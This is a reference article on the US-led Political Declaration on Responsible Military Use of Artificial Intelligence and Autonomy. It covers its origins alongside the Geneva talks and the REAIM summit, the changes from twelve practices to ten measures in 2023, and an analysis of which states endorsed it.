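# Best-practice exchange under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

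## Military AI diplomacy before the declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement by governments on how armed forces should develop and use AI. The United States launched it in February 2023 and released a revised text that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it (Palayer and Bruun, "Artificial intelligence and international peace and security", Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook, 2025). In March 2024 the endorsing states met in Washington and formed three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. In these groups, officials were to share how they test, document, review and supervise military AI, without agreeing binding rules.

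The arrangement grew mainly out of two circumstances in early 2023: a negotiation in Geneva was deadlocked, and the US government wanted other armed forces to adopt a set of Pentagon policies.

### Military AI and autonomy

The Declaration uses "AI" to mean "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns or making predictions. This covers more than weapons. The legal survey *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) lists other uses, including communications, intelligence, logistics, planning, surveillance and training. Military AI therefore includes programs that an army uses to predict when a truck engine will fail or to search drone video for vehicles. It also includes decision support, which is software that suggests targets or courses of action to a commander, who then decides.

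According to Palayer and Bruun, diplomats talked mostly about autonomous weapons for about a decade and widened the discussion to other military uses of AI only from 2023, as reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine added urgency. The wider scope matters because software can contribute to a wrongful killing without controlling a weapon. For example, a program may label a civilian as a fighter, a tired analyst may accept the label, and the civilian may then be killed with an ordinary bomb.

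The Declaration's title names both AI and autonomy because neither covers the other. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person once someone has switched it on, whatever technology it uses. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", a definition that doesn't mention AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, arguably met this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Homing on a radar signal does not require machine learning. A Pentagon official made the same distinction in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), saying that some future autonomous weapons will contain no AI. Conversely, a program that translates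 intercepted messages is AI, but it is not a weapon and has hardly any autonomy.

The Pentagon also recognises two lesser degrees of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person watches and can stop it. The same weapon can move between these categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole attack mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to strike. The Altius was semi-autonomous partly because of orders and operating procedures, which one military can describe to another without handing over the drone.

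### Political declarations and treaties

A political declaration is a text that governments publicly support without taking on the legal duties that a treaty would create. A government that endorses one and then ignores it faces embarrassment at most. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* quotes the State Department as calling its text "non-legally binding guidelines describing best practices". A state endorses the Declaration by telling the United States that it supports it.

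Governments choose non-binding political declarations partly because they usually need no parliamentary ratification, so states can adopt them faster than treaties. The sponsor can also revise the text without calling a diplomatic conference. Cautious states can join with little risk, and because nobody can enforce the text, it can cover practical details (training, record-keeping, test procedures) that lawyers would fight over line by line in a treaty.

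A further reason was Washington's view that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applied to AI and needed careful application more than new rules. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* points out that a non-binding text leaves armed forces flexibility and implies that existing law is adequate.

The other side rejected that implication. Numerous states, along with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude one by 2026. Treaty supporters thought voluntary good practice would be harmful if governments could use it as a reason to stop negotiating. A state can endorse a declaration and still want a treaty, but the two efforts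 competed for diplomatic attention.

### Geneva and The Hague

That argument took place mainly in Geneva, in the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty restricting arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The treaty's member states began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created the group in 2016. It has met since 2017 and works by consensus, which in practice lets a single government block a result.

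In 2019 the parties to the convention endorsed guiding principles that the group had drafted, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Progress then slowed. By 2023 a clear majority wanted a binding instrument, but the United States and others opposed one. The participants also had not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Palayer and Bruun report that Russia and Türkiye regarded an agreed definition as a precondition for discussing regulation, while most others were content with a working description.

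At the group's May 2023 session, three months after the Declaration's launch, the United States and six partners (Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom) submitted draft articles that restated existing law and listed ways of complying with it. Other states and the chair submitted their own proposals. The group adopted none of the proposals and ended the session with four sets of non-binding conclusions.

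Two features of the Geneva talks help explain why a separate forum for practice seemed worthwhile. The group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which excludes intelligence software and decision support. Delegates also agreed most on practical measures. In 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun, there was broad support for risk-reducing measures of the kind the group had long discussed, such as rigorous testing, legal reviews and user training. Delegates disagreed over whether such measures should be compulsory. A forum that set this question aside could, in principle, start on the measures themselves.

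The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a newer forum than the Geneva group, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Others have followed. REAIM covered all military uses of AI, unlike the Geneva group. Non-governmental organisations attend the Geneva talks as observers of a negotiation between states, whereas REAIM had no negotiating mandate and was meant as a common platform for governments, companies, academics and civil society. Representatives of 57 governments agreed a "call to action", a short non-binding text that invited states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles for military AI. China joined, but Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. Russia was also absent because the organisers had not invited it.

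The United States unveiled the Declaration on the second day of the REAIM summit, to a large and fairly sympathetic audience. But a two-day public event with industry in the room is a poor place for defence officials to discuss how their own systems fail, and the later exchange was for governments only.

### The US policies behind the text

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the Declaration as an international version of texts that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. The most important of these are two Pentagon texts.

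The older is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it on 21 November 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to what it called unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things that nobody intended to attack. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's list of causes included human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. The policy treats most of these as engineering and training problems.

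The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense reported that the new version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a standing working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, as US diplomats explained in 2016, the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon operates.

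The Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to show through testing that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or break off or request further operator input. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

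People often read the directive as a ban on killer robots. It is nothing of the kind, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects the error directly: US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Critics begin from the same fact. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic reviewed the 2023 version and warned, in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, that it could make such weapons easier to develop. They have a point, in that a clear approval route is also a route to approval. The Declaration took over this character, since it too is guidance for armed forces that intend to go ahead. (The directive itself is due to change: the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order for an updated version.)

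The other text is the Pentagon's list of AI ethics principles from February 2020. It applies to all the department's AI, including the logistics and intelligence software that the directive leaves out.

| Principle | What the department undertook |
| --- | --- |
| Responsible | Staff use judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
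| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliable | Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance within those uses over its whole life |
| Governable | Engineers build in ways to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves |

In October 2021, NATO adopted principles that closely resemble these. Most US allies in Europe had therefore accepted much of the Declaration's content before it existed, which probably made endorsing it easier.

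### Assurance, testing and legal review

Three terms from this field recur in the working groups' remits. To illustrate them, suppose a defence ministry buys a program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video.

Test and evaluation uses trials and analysis to establish what a system can and cannot do. To evaluate a program that marks tanks in video, testers would run it on footage it had never processed, filmed at dusk, in snow and over farmland, and count the tanks it missed and the tractors it marked as tanks.

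Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system does what it is meant to do, safely enough, in its stated use. Test results supply much of the evidence, but someone still has to argue that they justify that use. The ministry might conclude that the program is good enough to flag places for an analyst to look at again, in daylight and over terrain like that in the trials, and that nobody should rely on it to choose targets.

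In a legal review, a state checks whether it can lawfully use a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. If engineers later put the program into a munition that homes in on whatever the program marks, lawyers would have to ask whether a commander could direct that munition at military targets and spare civilians. The number of tractors the program misidentified would be part of their evidence. The United States has carried out such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*).

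Machine learning makes testing harder to complete. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on new battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Wood and Hamilton observe that testing one version can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next, and they doubt that cutting bureaucracy would solve the problem.

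### More buyers than testers

The State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) began with the statement that "an increasing number of States are developing military AI capabilities". Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic named ten that were investing heavily, including the United States, China, Iran and Turkey. Many more States can buy what those ten make. A 2021 UN report described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating forces. Some analysts think the drones in Libya chose their own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. In either case, the force using the drone had not designed it and had to decide for itself how far to trust it.

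There seems to be no public count of the armed forces that have a policy for testing AI, or staff able to carry one out. The common belief that few do rests on indirect signs. One is that the governments in The Hague thought it necessary to invite one another to write national frameworks. Another is that the Pentagon, with far more money and experience than most, was still building the basics in January 2023. The reissued directive assigned officials to set test standards for autonomous weapons, write guidance on testing AI, and develop courses and certification for testers.

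Smaller ministries would have to do the same work with a handful of people, or buy on the supplier's word. Through exchange, they could save effort by borrowing another government's test plan, learning which failures had turned up elsewhere, or copying the questions that more experienced reviewers put to contractors. The United States had its own interest in this, since it fights alongside many of these ministries' forces and their mistakes would affect it. It called responsible military use of AI a "shared challenge", which the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) quotes as the Declaration's underlying rationale.

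## How the text was written and revised, February to November 2023

Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, launched the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the last day of the REAIM summit. She said, "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms" on military AI, according to Sterling's Reuters report. The United States was then the only state backing the text, and it announced no other endorsing states for more than eight months. Meanwhile, US officials revised the wording with other governments, and the twelve practices in the February text became ten measures in the November version. These discussions were largely private, so the best evidence of what the governments disagreed about is the difference between the two versions.

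### The summit's own text

The *REAIM Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), the governments' joint text, has 25 numbered paragraphs. The document is loose and does not contain the word "weapon". Its supporters warn that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before enough research and testing. They want people to remain responsible for decisions, and staff to understand the limits of the systems they use. In several paragraphs, they encourage states to share good practices and lessons learnt, partly to understand one another's national policies, and companies to share theirs as far as security and trade secrets allow.

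The idea that governments should share information about military AI had broad support from the start, including from China. But the Call does not list practices against which a defence ministry could check itself. Unlike the Declaration, it does not address whether a ministry's staff should be able to audit a system or how senior the officials overseeing a new weapon should be.

In his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, thanked the United States for having "already responded to our call to action". His wording was more courteous than accurate, since the United States unveiled its text the same day and must have drafted it earlier.

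US officials presented the Declaration as a starting point. Jenkins thought it could be "a focal point for international cooperation", according to The Independent. The State Department hoped it would be "a foundation for the international community", according to an email quoted in Nextgov's *State Department Proposes International Principles for Responsible Military AI* (2023). In August, when there were still no endorsing states to announce, another official called it a "launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states", as recorded in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*.

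### From twelve practices to ten measures

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February list in full. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the final text 9 November 2023 in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The final text keeps ten of the twelve practices, each as a separate measure. The drafters cut the practice on human control of nuclear weapons and moved the one on continuing discussions into a separate list of undertakings. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, the think-tank researcher Michael Depp (2024) mistakenly counts the pledge to continue discussions among the things the drafters abandoned.

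The table paraphrases the ten measures and notes what changed in each.

| Measure | What a state should do | Change from February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Get its armed forces to adopt these principles and act on them | February's version also called for publishing principles |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, so that its forces use AI lawfully; consider how AI could help them follow the law of war and protect civilians | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; the part about using AI to protect civilians is new |
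| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and fielding of high-consequence applications, including weapons | "All" such applications lost the "all"; "effectively and appropriately" is new |
| D | Act early to reduce bias that nobody intended | "Deliberate steps" became "proactive steps" |
| E | Make sure that the staff concerned take due care when they build, field or use AI | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" disappeared |
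| F | Enable its own defence staff to understand and audit the methods, data, design procedures and records behind a system | February's version called for auditability, without naming the auditors |
| G | Train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to know its limits and not to trust it blindly | The warning about excessive trust is new |
| H | Give each system specific uses and build it for them | None |
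| I | Test each system rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and check that a system that keeps learning stays safe | Monitoring became an example of how to check, where it had been the required method |
| J | Put safeguards against failure in place, such as ways to detect unintended effects and to shut a system down | The ability to shut down became an example, where it had been a requirement |

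The softening is clearest in measures B, I and J. Under the February text, states were to make sure that their forces would "only" use AI lawfully; the November text drops "only". February's measure J had states build in the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, but the November version lists this as one possible safeguard among others. There is a reasonable case for this second change, because the measures also apply to payroll software, as the Lieber Institute commentary notes, and an off switch matters less there than on an armed drone. The new measure J is also wider in one respect, since it covers "failures" rather than only "serious failures".

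Other edits strengthened the text. The November version added the second half of measure B, on using AI to protect civilians, and the reference in measure G to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. Its introductory paragraph also requires compliance with applicable international law in general, where the February version mentioned only humanitarian law.

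It is harder to judge whether the revision strengthened measure F. Depp considers it stronger because developers must now make their methods transparent as well as auditable. But the new wording specifies that this is for a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and the Lieber Institute commentary confirms that nobody outside that state's defence establishment need see anything. A government can therefore fully satisfy measure F and still have nothing to show other endorsing states at an exchange of best practices.

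The revision dropped two phrases that clearly came from the Pentagon. One, "deliberate steps" to minimise bias, came from the Defense Department's ethics principles and became "proactive steps". Depp reads the change to mean that states should fix bias before it shows. The new wording may simply follow NATO's own principle on bias, quoted in the Lieber Institute commentary, which already said "proactive steps".

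The other deleted phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", matters more. It echoes the central rule of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and without it, the ten measures have no general statement about how much a person should decide. The introduction still requires a "responsible human chain of command and control", and measure G calls for users to make informed judgments. Neither Depp nor the Lieber commentary mentions the cut. Perhaps treaty supporters thought the phrase too weak, or some armed forces thought it too strong.

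Under the February text, the endorsing states' continuing discussions were to include how to apply the practices when they export military AI. The November text does not mention exports, so states can still discuss them but no longer undertake to do so. This might have been the most useful topic for the many armed forces that buy AI from others, since the seller and its government are likely to know most about how a system performed in trials.

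Finally, the definition of AI changed. Its last example of what AI does was "taking action" in February and "generating recommendations" in November. The same passage still covers AI that steers an autonomous vehicle or weapon, so the scope did not shrink, but the emphasis moved towards software that advises people.

### Why the nuclear clause went

Under the February text, states were to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and made the same commitment jointly with Britain and France that year. The clause would have allowed a military to use AI to sort radar data for early warning, so long as people remained in control of the critical steps. It attracted much of the early press attention, some of it inaccurate. DefenseScoop's *US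 trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described it as keeping AI out of any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, which would have been a stricter requirement.

According to Depp, the clause was dropped because many of the states that later signed were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may object even to a rule for launching them responsibly, because it may see the rule as an admission that they can be launched responsibly. Such a government would also gain little by endorsing the clause, because it has no launch procedure of its own to change.

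Depp names no state and cites no official for this. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, gives a vaguer account that is closer to the source. It cites Jenkins's remarks at the launch of the revised text on 13 November 2023, and reports that US consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". The two accounts are compatible, since a diplomat would describe an objection like the one Depp reports in such general terms. The SIPRI paper also notes that some states without nuclear weapons regard talks on reducing nuclear risk as a way of normalising the weapons, which makes Depp's explanation more plausible.

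Despite this objection, the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a text with the same words on human control, and more than 60 countries supported it. Either discussion since 2023 had changed some minds, or fewer governments objected in 2023 than "many" suggests.

Removing the nuclear commitment probably made little practical difference to the Declaration. Depp himself thought it would not significantly affect US policy, and Britain and France had made the same commitment. Most of the nuclear-armed states whose position was unclear did not endorse the Declaration anyway, and the United States pursued the commitment with them separately. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging technology, said in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) that the United States had invited other countries to make the commitment.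 Depp suggested raising it among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. The removal also made the Declaration easier to use as a basis for exchange, because officials could hardly have discussed their practices for nuclear command with states that have no nuclear weapons.

### What endorsing states undertake

A shorter list of things that endorsing states "will" do follows the ten measures. They will apply the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI. They will make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. They will also support other suitable efforts towards responsible and lawful use, and promote the measures to the rest of the world, without prejudice to ongoing talks elsewhere, such as those in Geneva.

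In the February version, publishing principles was itself one of the practices. The November version's undertaking on publicity sets no format or deadline for the information and assigns no one to read it. A government can meet it with a press release and a paragraph on a ministry website, without disclosing its actual procedures.

The remaining undertakings created the exchange. Endorsing states will continue discussing how to develop, deploy and use military AI responsibly and lawfully. They will also promote effective implementation of the measures, and refine them or add new ones as they find appropriate. The February practice on discussions had not specified who should take part. The November text places the discussions "among the endorsing States", so a state would normally have to endorse the Declaration to participate. This wording also left out companies and campaigners, whom the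 Call to Action had deliberately included. The Lieber Institute commentary, published on the day of the November launch, announced that meetings to share best practices and lessons learned would begin early in 2024.

### Must, should and appropriate

The November text uses "must" only where it restates that military AI has to comply with international law, which binds states whether or not they endorse the Declaration. All ten measures use "should". The undertakings use "will", which sounds firmer than "should" but is no more binding.

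Qualifying words also leave room for discretion. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, but in only three of the February practices they derive from. "Relevant" limits who must take care (measure E) and who must be able to audit a system (measure F).

The most detailed defence of these words is the Lieber Institute commentary, whose co-author Shawn Steene helped develop the Declaration as a Pentagon adviser. In its reading, "appropriate" means that the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the testing and the stronger the safeguards should be. "Relevant" is there because different people design, field and operate a system, and not all of them need to do everything. The drafters wrote "minimize" bias because eliminating it is impossible. They specified "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate, as when an army sets its promotion software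 to favour officers who speak foreign languages.

These explanations are sensible, but they come from somebody who wanted the text to succeed, and the sliding scale appears in the commentary, not in the Declaration. Suppose two ministries buy the same program for marking tanks in drone video. One tests it for six months in several kinds of terrain. The other watches the supplier's demonstration, decides that this was appropriate for a tool that only advises analysts, and puts it into service. Measure I also requires the testing to be "rigorous", so the second ministry would need to justify its decision, but nobody has the authority to demand a justification.

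Measure C covers the "development and deployment" of high-consequence applications but, as the Lieber Institute commentary points out, not their use. Under this wording, senior officials should oversee an autonomous weapon while engineers build it and before troops receive it. The more general measures on law, care and training cover how troops then use it.

This latitude fits the finding in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* that the non-binding approach as a whole gives armed forces flexibility.

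### The charge of vagueness

Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* criticized the February text for not specifying how much human oversight an AI weapon needs. It added that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" seemed to retreat from the view of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, who had told the site that AI systems should always have "humans in the loop". The November text is worse on this point because the drafters deleted the vague phrase.

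Others were more troubled by the lack of enforcement. On the day of the launch, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) quoted its senior fellow Michael Klare, who found the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but objected that any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration the most backward position any state had taken in years and an attempt to undermine a treaty.

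Klare was right about enforcement, and the Declaration's defenders hardly dispute it. They reply that many states would accept a modest text and could build on it later. Lauren Kahn, an analyst quoted in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, called the Declaration's contents "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". Horowitz likewise described them as norms that all countries should be able to support.

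Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Declaration, gave the fullest version of the argument to Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. She said that governments did not yet agree on what counts as AI, and that a treaty is unenforceable if its parties understand its terms differently. She added that the technology changes so fast that a fixed legal text might soon be out of date. She accepted that the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by letting its members update its lists of chemicals, but said those members had started with an agreed subject. Asked whether she saw a place for a binding agreement on military AI, she answered "Eventually, yes", if states could reach consensus on how to proceed.

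Part of this is convincing. The February text had no announced endorsers besides the United States, which wrote it, and the revised one had dozens within weeks, though months of US diplomacy must have helped as well as the new wording. The argument about definitions is weaker. The Declaration uses only a working description of AI, and most states in the Geneva talks were content with one for autonomous weapons. Washington's opposition to a binding instrument in Geneva also suggests that "eventually" may be a long way off.

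Depp, who supported the Declaration, saw a different problem with the appeal to common sense. Writing down a norm that everyone already agrees with changes nobody's behaviour. He thought the text would begin to constrain governments only once it drew in undecided states that would not otherwise have followed it, and he looked for them in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

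## Which states endorsed the declaration, November 2023 to 2026

The revised text gained most of its endorsements within two weeks. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute commentary. The total reached 46 by 13 November and 58 in the latest official count, for March 2025.

### The count

Early counts of endorsing states differ slightly, mostly because some leave out the United States. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* gives 31 nations at the time of Harris's announcement and 45 foreign governments in mid-November. The State Department's statement of 13 November lists the same 45 governments plus the United States. The department soon raised the total to 47 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

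Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number of endorsing states at 54 at the time of the March 2024 plenary. Palayer and Bruun put it at 58 at the end of December 2024, and the United States gave the same figure for March 2025 in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. So 14 states joined in the twelve days after Harris spoke, eight in the next four months, and only four in the rest of 2024. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fairly calls the initiative "slow-expanding".

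Since March 2025, no government seems to have announced that it was joining or leaving. The Declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so a state that lost interest could stop sending officials and still be counted among the 58 endorsers. That total is a poor guide to how many governments still take part.

Israel was not on the November 2023 list, and The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* still counted it among the absentees in March 2024. In 2025, Israel told the UN that it had "recently endorsed" the Declaration and looked forward to joining future meetings. It was probably one of the four states that joined between the plenary and the end of 2024.

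### Who the endorsers are

Israel, Bahrain and the Dominican Republic can be added to the 46 states of November 2023 as later endorsers. Akin Gump lists Bahrain among the chairs of the working groups, and Depp mentions the Dominican Republic in Lawfare. The following counts cover only these 49 of the 58 endorsers.

Thirty-six of the 49 endorsing states are in Europe, counting Türkiye, Armenia and Georgia. Four are in Africa (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), four in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), three in the Americas (Canada, the Dominican Republic and the United States) and two in the Middle East (Bahrain and Israel). Depp had hoped to win over undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, but only six endorsing states are from those regions.

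The next table sorts the 48 foreign governments by their formal military ties to the United States. "Major non-NATO ally" is a status in US law that makes defence trade and cooperation easier but does not oblige the United States to provide military help.

| Tie to the United States | Number | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NATO member | 29 | Albania, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, Netherlands, North Macedonia, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden (from March 2024), Türkiye, United Kingdom |
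| Another mutual-defence treaty | 4 | Australia, Dominican Republic, Japan, South Korea |
| Major non-NATO ally without such a treaty | 3 | Bahrain, Israel, Morocco |
| None of these | 12 | Armenia, Austria, Cyprus, Georgia, Ireland, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Malta, San Marino, Singapore |

States that build military AI are harder to separate from those that mainly buy it, because many do both and governments publish little about either. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, names ten of the foreign endorsers as leading AI developers: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. That list concerns AI in general. Adding the United States, Israel and Türkiye, as well as Italy and Sweden for their large arms industries, makes 15 of the 49 builders and leaves 34 that mainly buy. A few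 more, such as Spain or Estonia, could arguably count as builders, but buyers would still be a clear majority.

A few endorsers have almost no armed forces to which they could apply the ten measures. Iceland has no standing army, and San Marino's units are largely ceremonial. Türkiye also endorsed the Declaration, as did Libya, whose government used the disputed Turkish Kargu-2 drone. The forum thus includes at least one weapons supplier and its customer, although the November text no longer commits them to discussing exports.

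### Does membership follow US alliances?

Endorsement largely follows formal ties to the United States. Three quarters of the 48 foreign endorsers have one of the ties listed in the table, including 29 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States. The 15 builders are the United States, 13 of its formal allies, and Singapore.

Some US allies were nevertheless missing from the list in November 2023. Norway and Poland were the only absent NATO members, but Poland had co-sponsored the US draft articles in Geneva six months earlier. The Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, was also absent. Any of these three may be among the nine later endorsers not counted here. Brazil did not endorse the declaration either, although it has been a major non-NATO ally since 2019 and belongs to the Rio Treaty, the 1947 pact that puts the Dominican Republic in the table's second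 row.

Austria, which is neutral, is the obvious example of a state that joined without an alliance. It has also led much of the diplomacy that the United States resists, and it sponsored UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At the March 2024 plenary, it took on a role chairing one of the working groups. The next month it hosted a conference on regulating autonomous weapons that drew representatives of 144 countries, according to Palayer and Bruun. In Geneva, Austria argues that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment over these weapons, while the United States regards such control and judgment only as useful ways of complying with the law.

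Austria is less of an exception when endorsers are grouped by EU membership instead of NATO membership. On 13 November 2023, the list included 26 of the EU's 27 members, all except Poland. The neutral or non-aligned endorsers Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are all EU members. EU membership therefore predicts endorsement at least as well as a US alliance does and, unlike an alliance, accounts for the neutral states. It is unclear whether EU governments coordinated their decisions.

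Neither explanation accounts for Armenia, Liberia, Libya, Malawi or Singapore. Armenia was formally still a member of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's military alliance, when it endorsed a US text that Russia did not. Singapore has an interest in the subject because it develops AI and co-hosted the 2024 REAIM summit. But Kenya co-hosted the same summit and was not on the November 2023 list, so interest in the subject did not guarantee endorsement.

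An analyst quoted in The Blaze dismissed the endorsers as "a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations". The European core is quite uniform, but the phrase describes the rest well enough. The analyst added that the exchange was about sharing information rather than making policy, and that the countries with the most worrying military AI were absent.

### What endorsement costs and brings

A government can join without showing that it has a policy on military AI, a test range or an army. It takes on no legal duties. According to the US fact sheet quoted in the Lieber Institute commentary, the text preserves states' right of self-defence and their ability to develop military AI.

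The main burden of endorsing the declaration is the work that follows. According to the same commentary, measure A requires more than a political gesture, because a ministry has to adopt the measures and implement them. A large ministry that already follows NATO's principles may have to do little more than check its existing rules. A small one might have to write its first policy on the subject, train staff and find someone to send to meetings. But nobody checks compliance, so a small state can postpone most of this work and remain an endorser.

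In return, an endorsing state can take part in the exchange. The State Department promised endorsing states shared best practices, expert meetings and "capacity-building activities", which usually means training and advice for less experienced governments. Much of the US paperwork is public, including the directive on autonomous weapons, but a visiting official can ask how a reviewer decided that a test was good enough, which the directive does not explain.

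A few states attended the March 2024 plenary as observers without endorsing the declaration, so a cautious government could do the same before deciding whether to endorse.

Endorsing states also have a say in any changes to the measures, though the text sets no voting rule or other procedure for agreeing on them. A small state's influence therefore depends on how the United States runs the meetings and on whether the state's own diplomats volunteer. Bahrain's place among the chairs suggests that a small state can gain a prominent role by volunteering. But the United States told the UN in 2025 that its own approach was "the gold standard for the rest of the world", so it may be more willing to teach other states than to revise its text at a small partner's request.

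Endorsement has a less obvious drawback for states that want a treaty, because the United States can cite the number of endorsers in support of a position that several of them reject. In the same submission, the United States warned against over-regulation, argued that a new UN regulatory process would be inappropriate, and offered the Declaration's forum and its 58 members, presumably including Austria, as a collaborative alternative.

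Endorsement also shows little about which measures a government cares about. In its 2025 submission, Israel listed practical measures that states should take, several of them almost word for word from the Declaration: legal reviews, appropriate care by staff, and oversight by senior officials. It left out the measures on bias, auditing, training, testing and the ability to shut a system down. These include most of the technical measures, which a test engineer would most want to discuss. Israel introduced its list as a selection, so the omissions are not a rejection.

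### India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia

Several large military powers have stayed out of the Declaration, although joining appears to demand little of them. In March 2024, The Blaze named China, Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among them. None of these states was on the November 2023 list of endorsers, and nothing suggests that any has endorsed the Declaration since. Egypt, Indonesia and Pakistan, which also have large armed forces, were not on that list either. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have explained their absence publicly, so their reasons have to be inferred from their actions in other forums.

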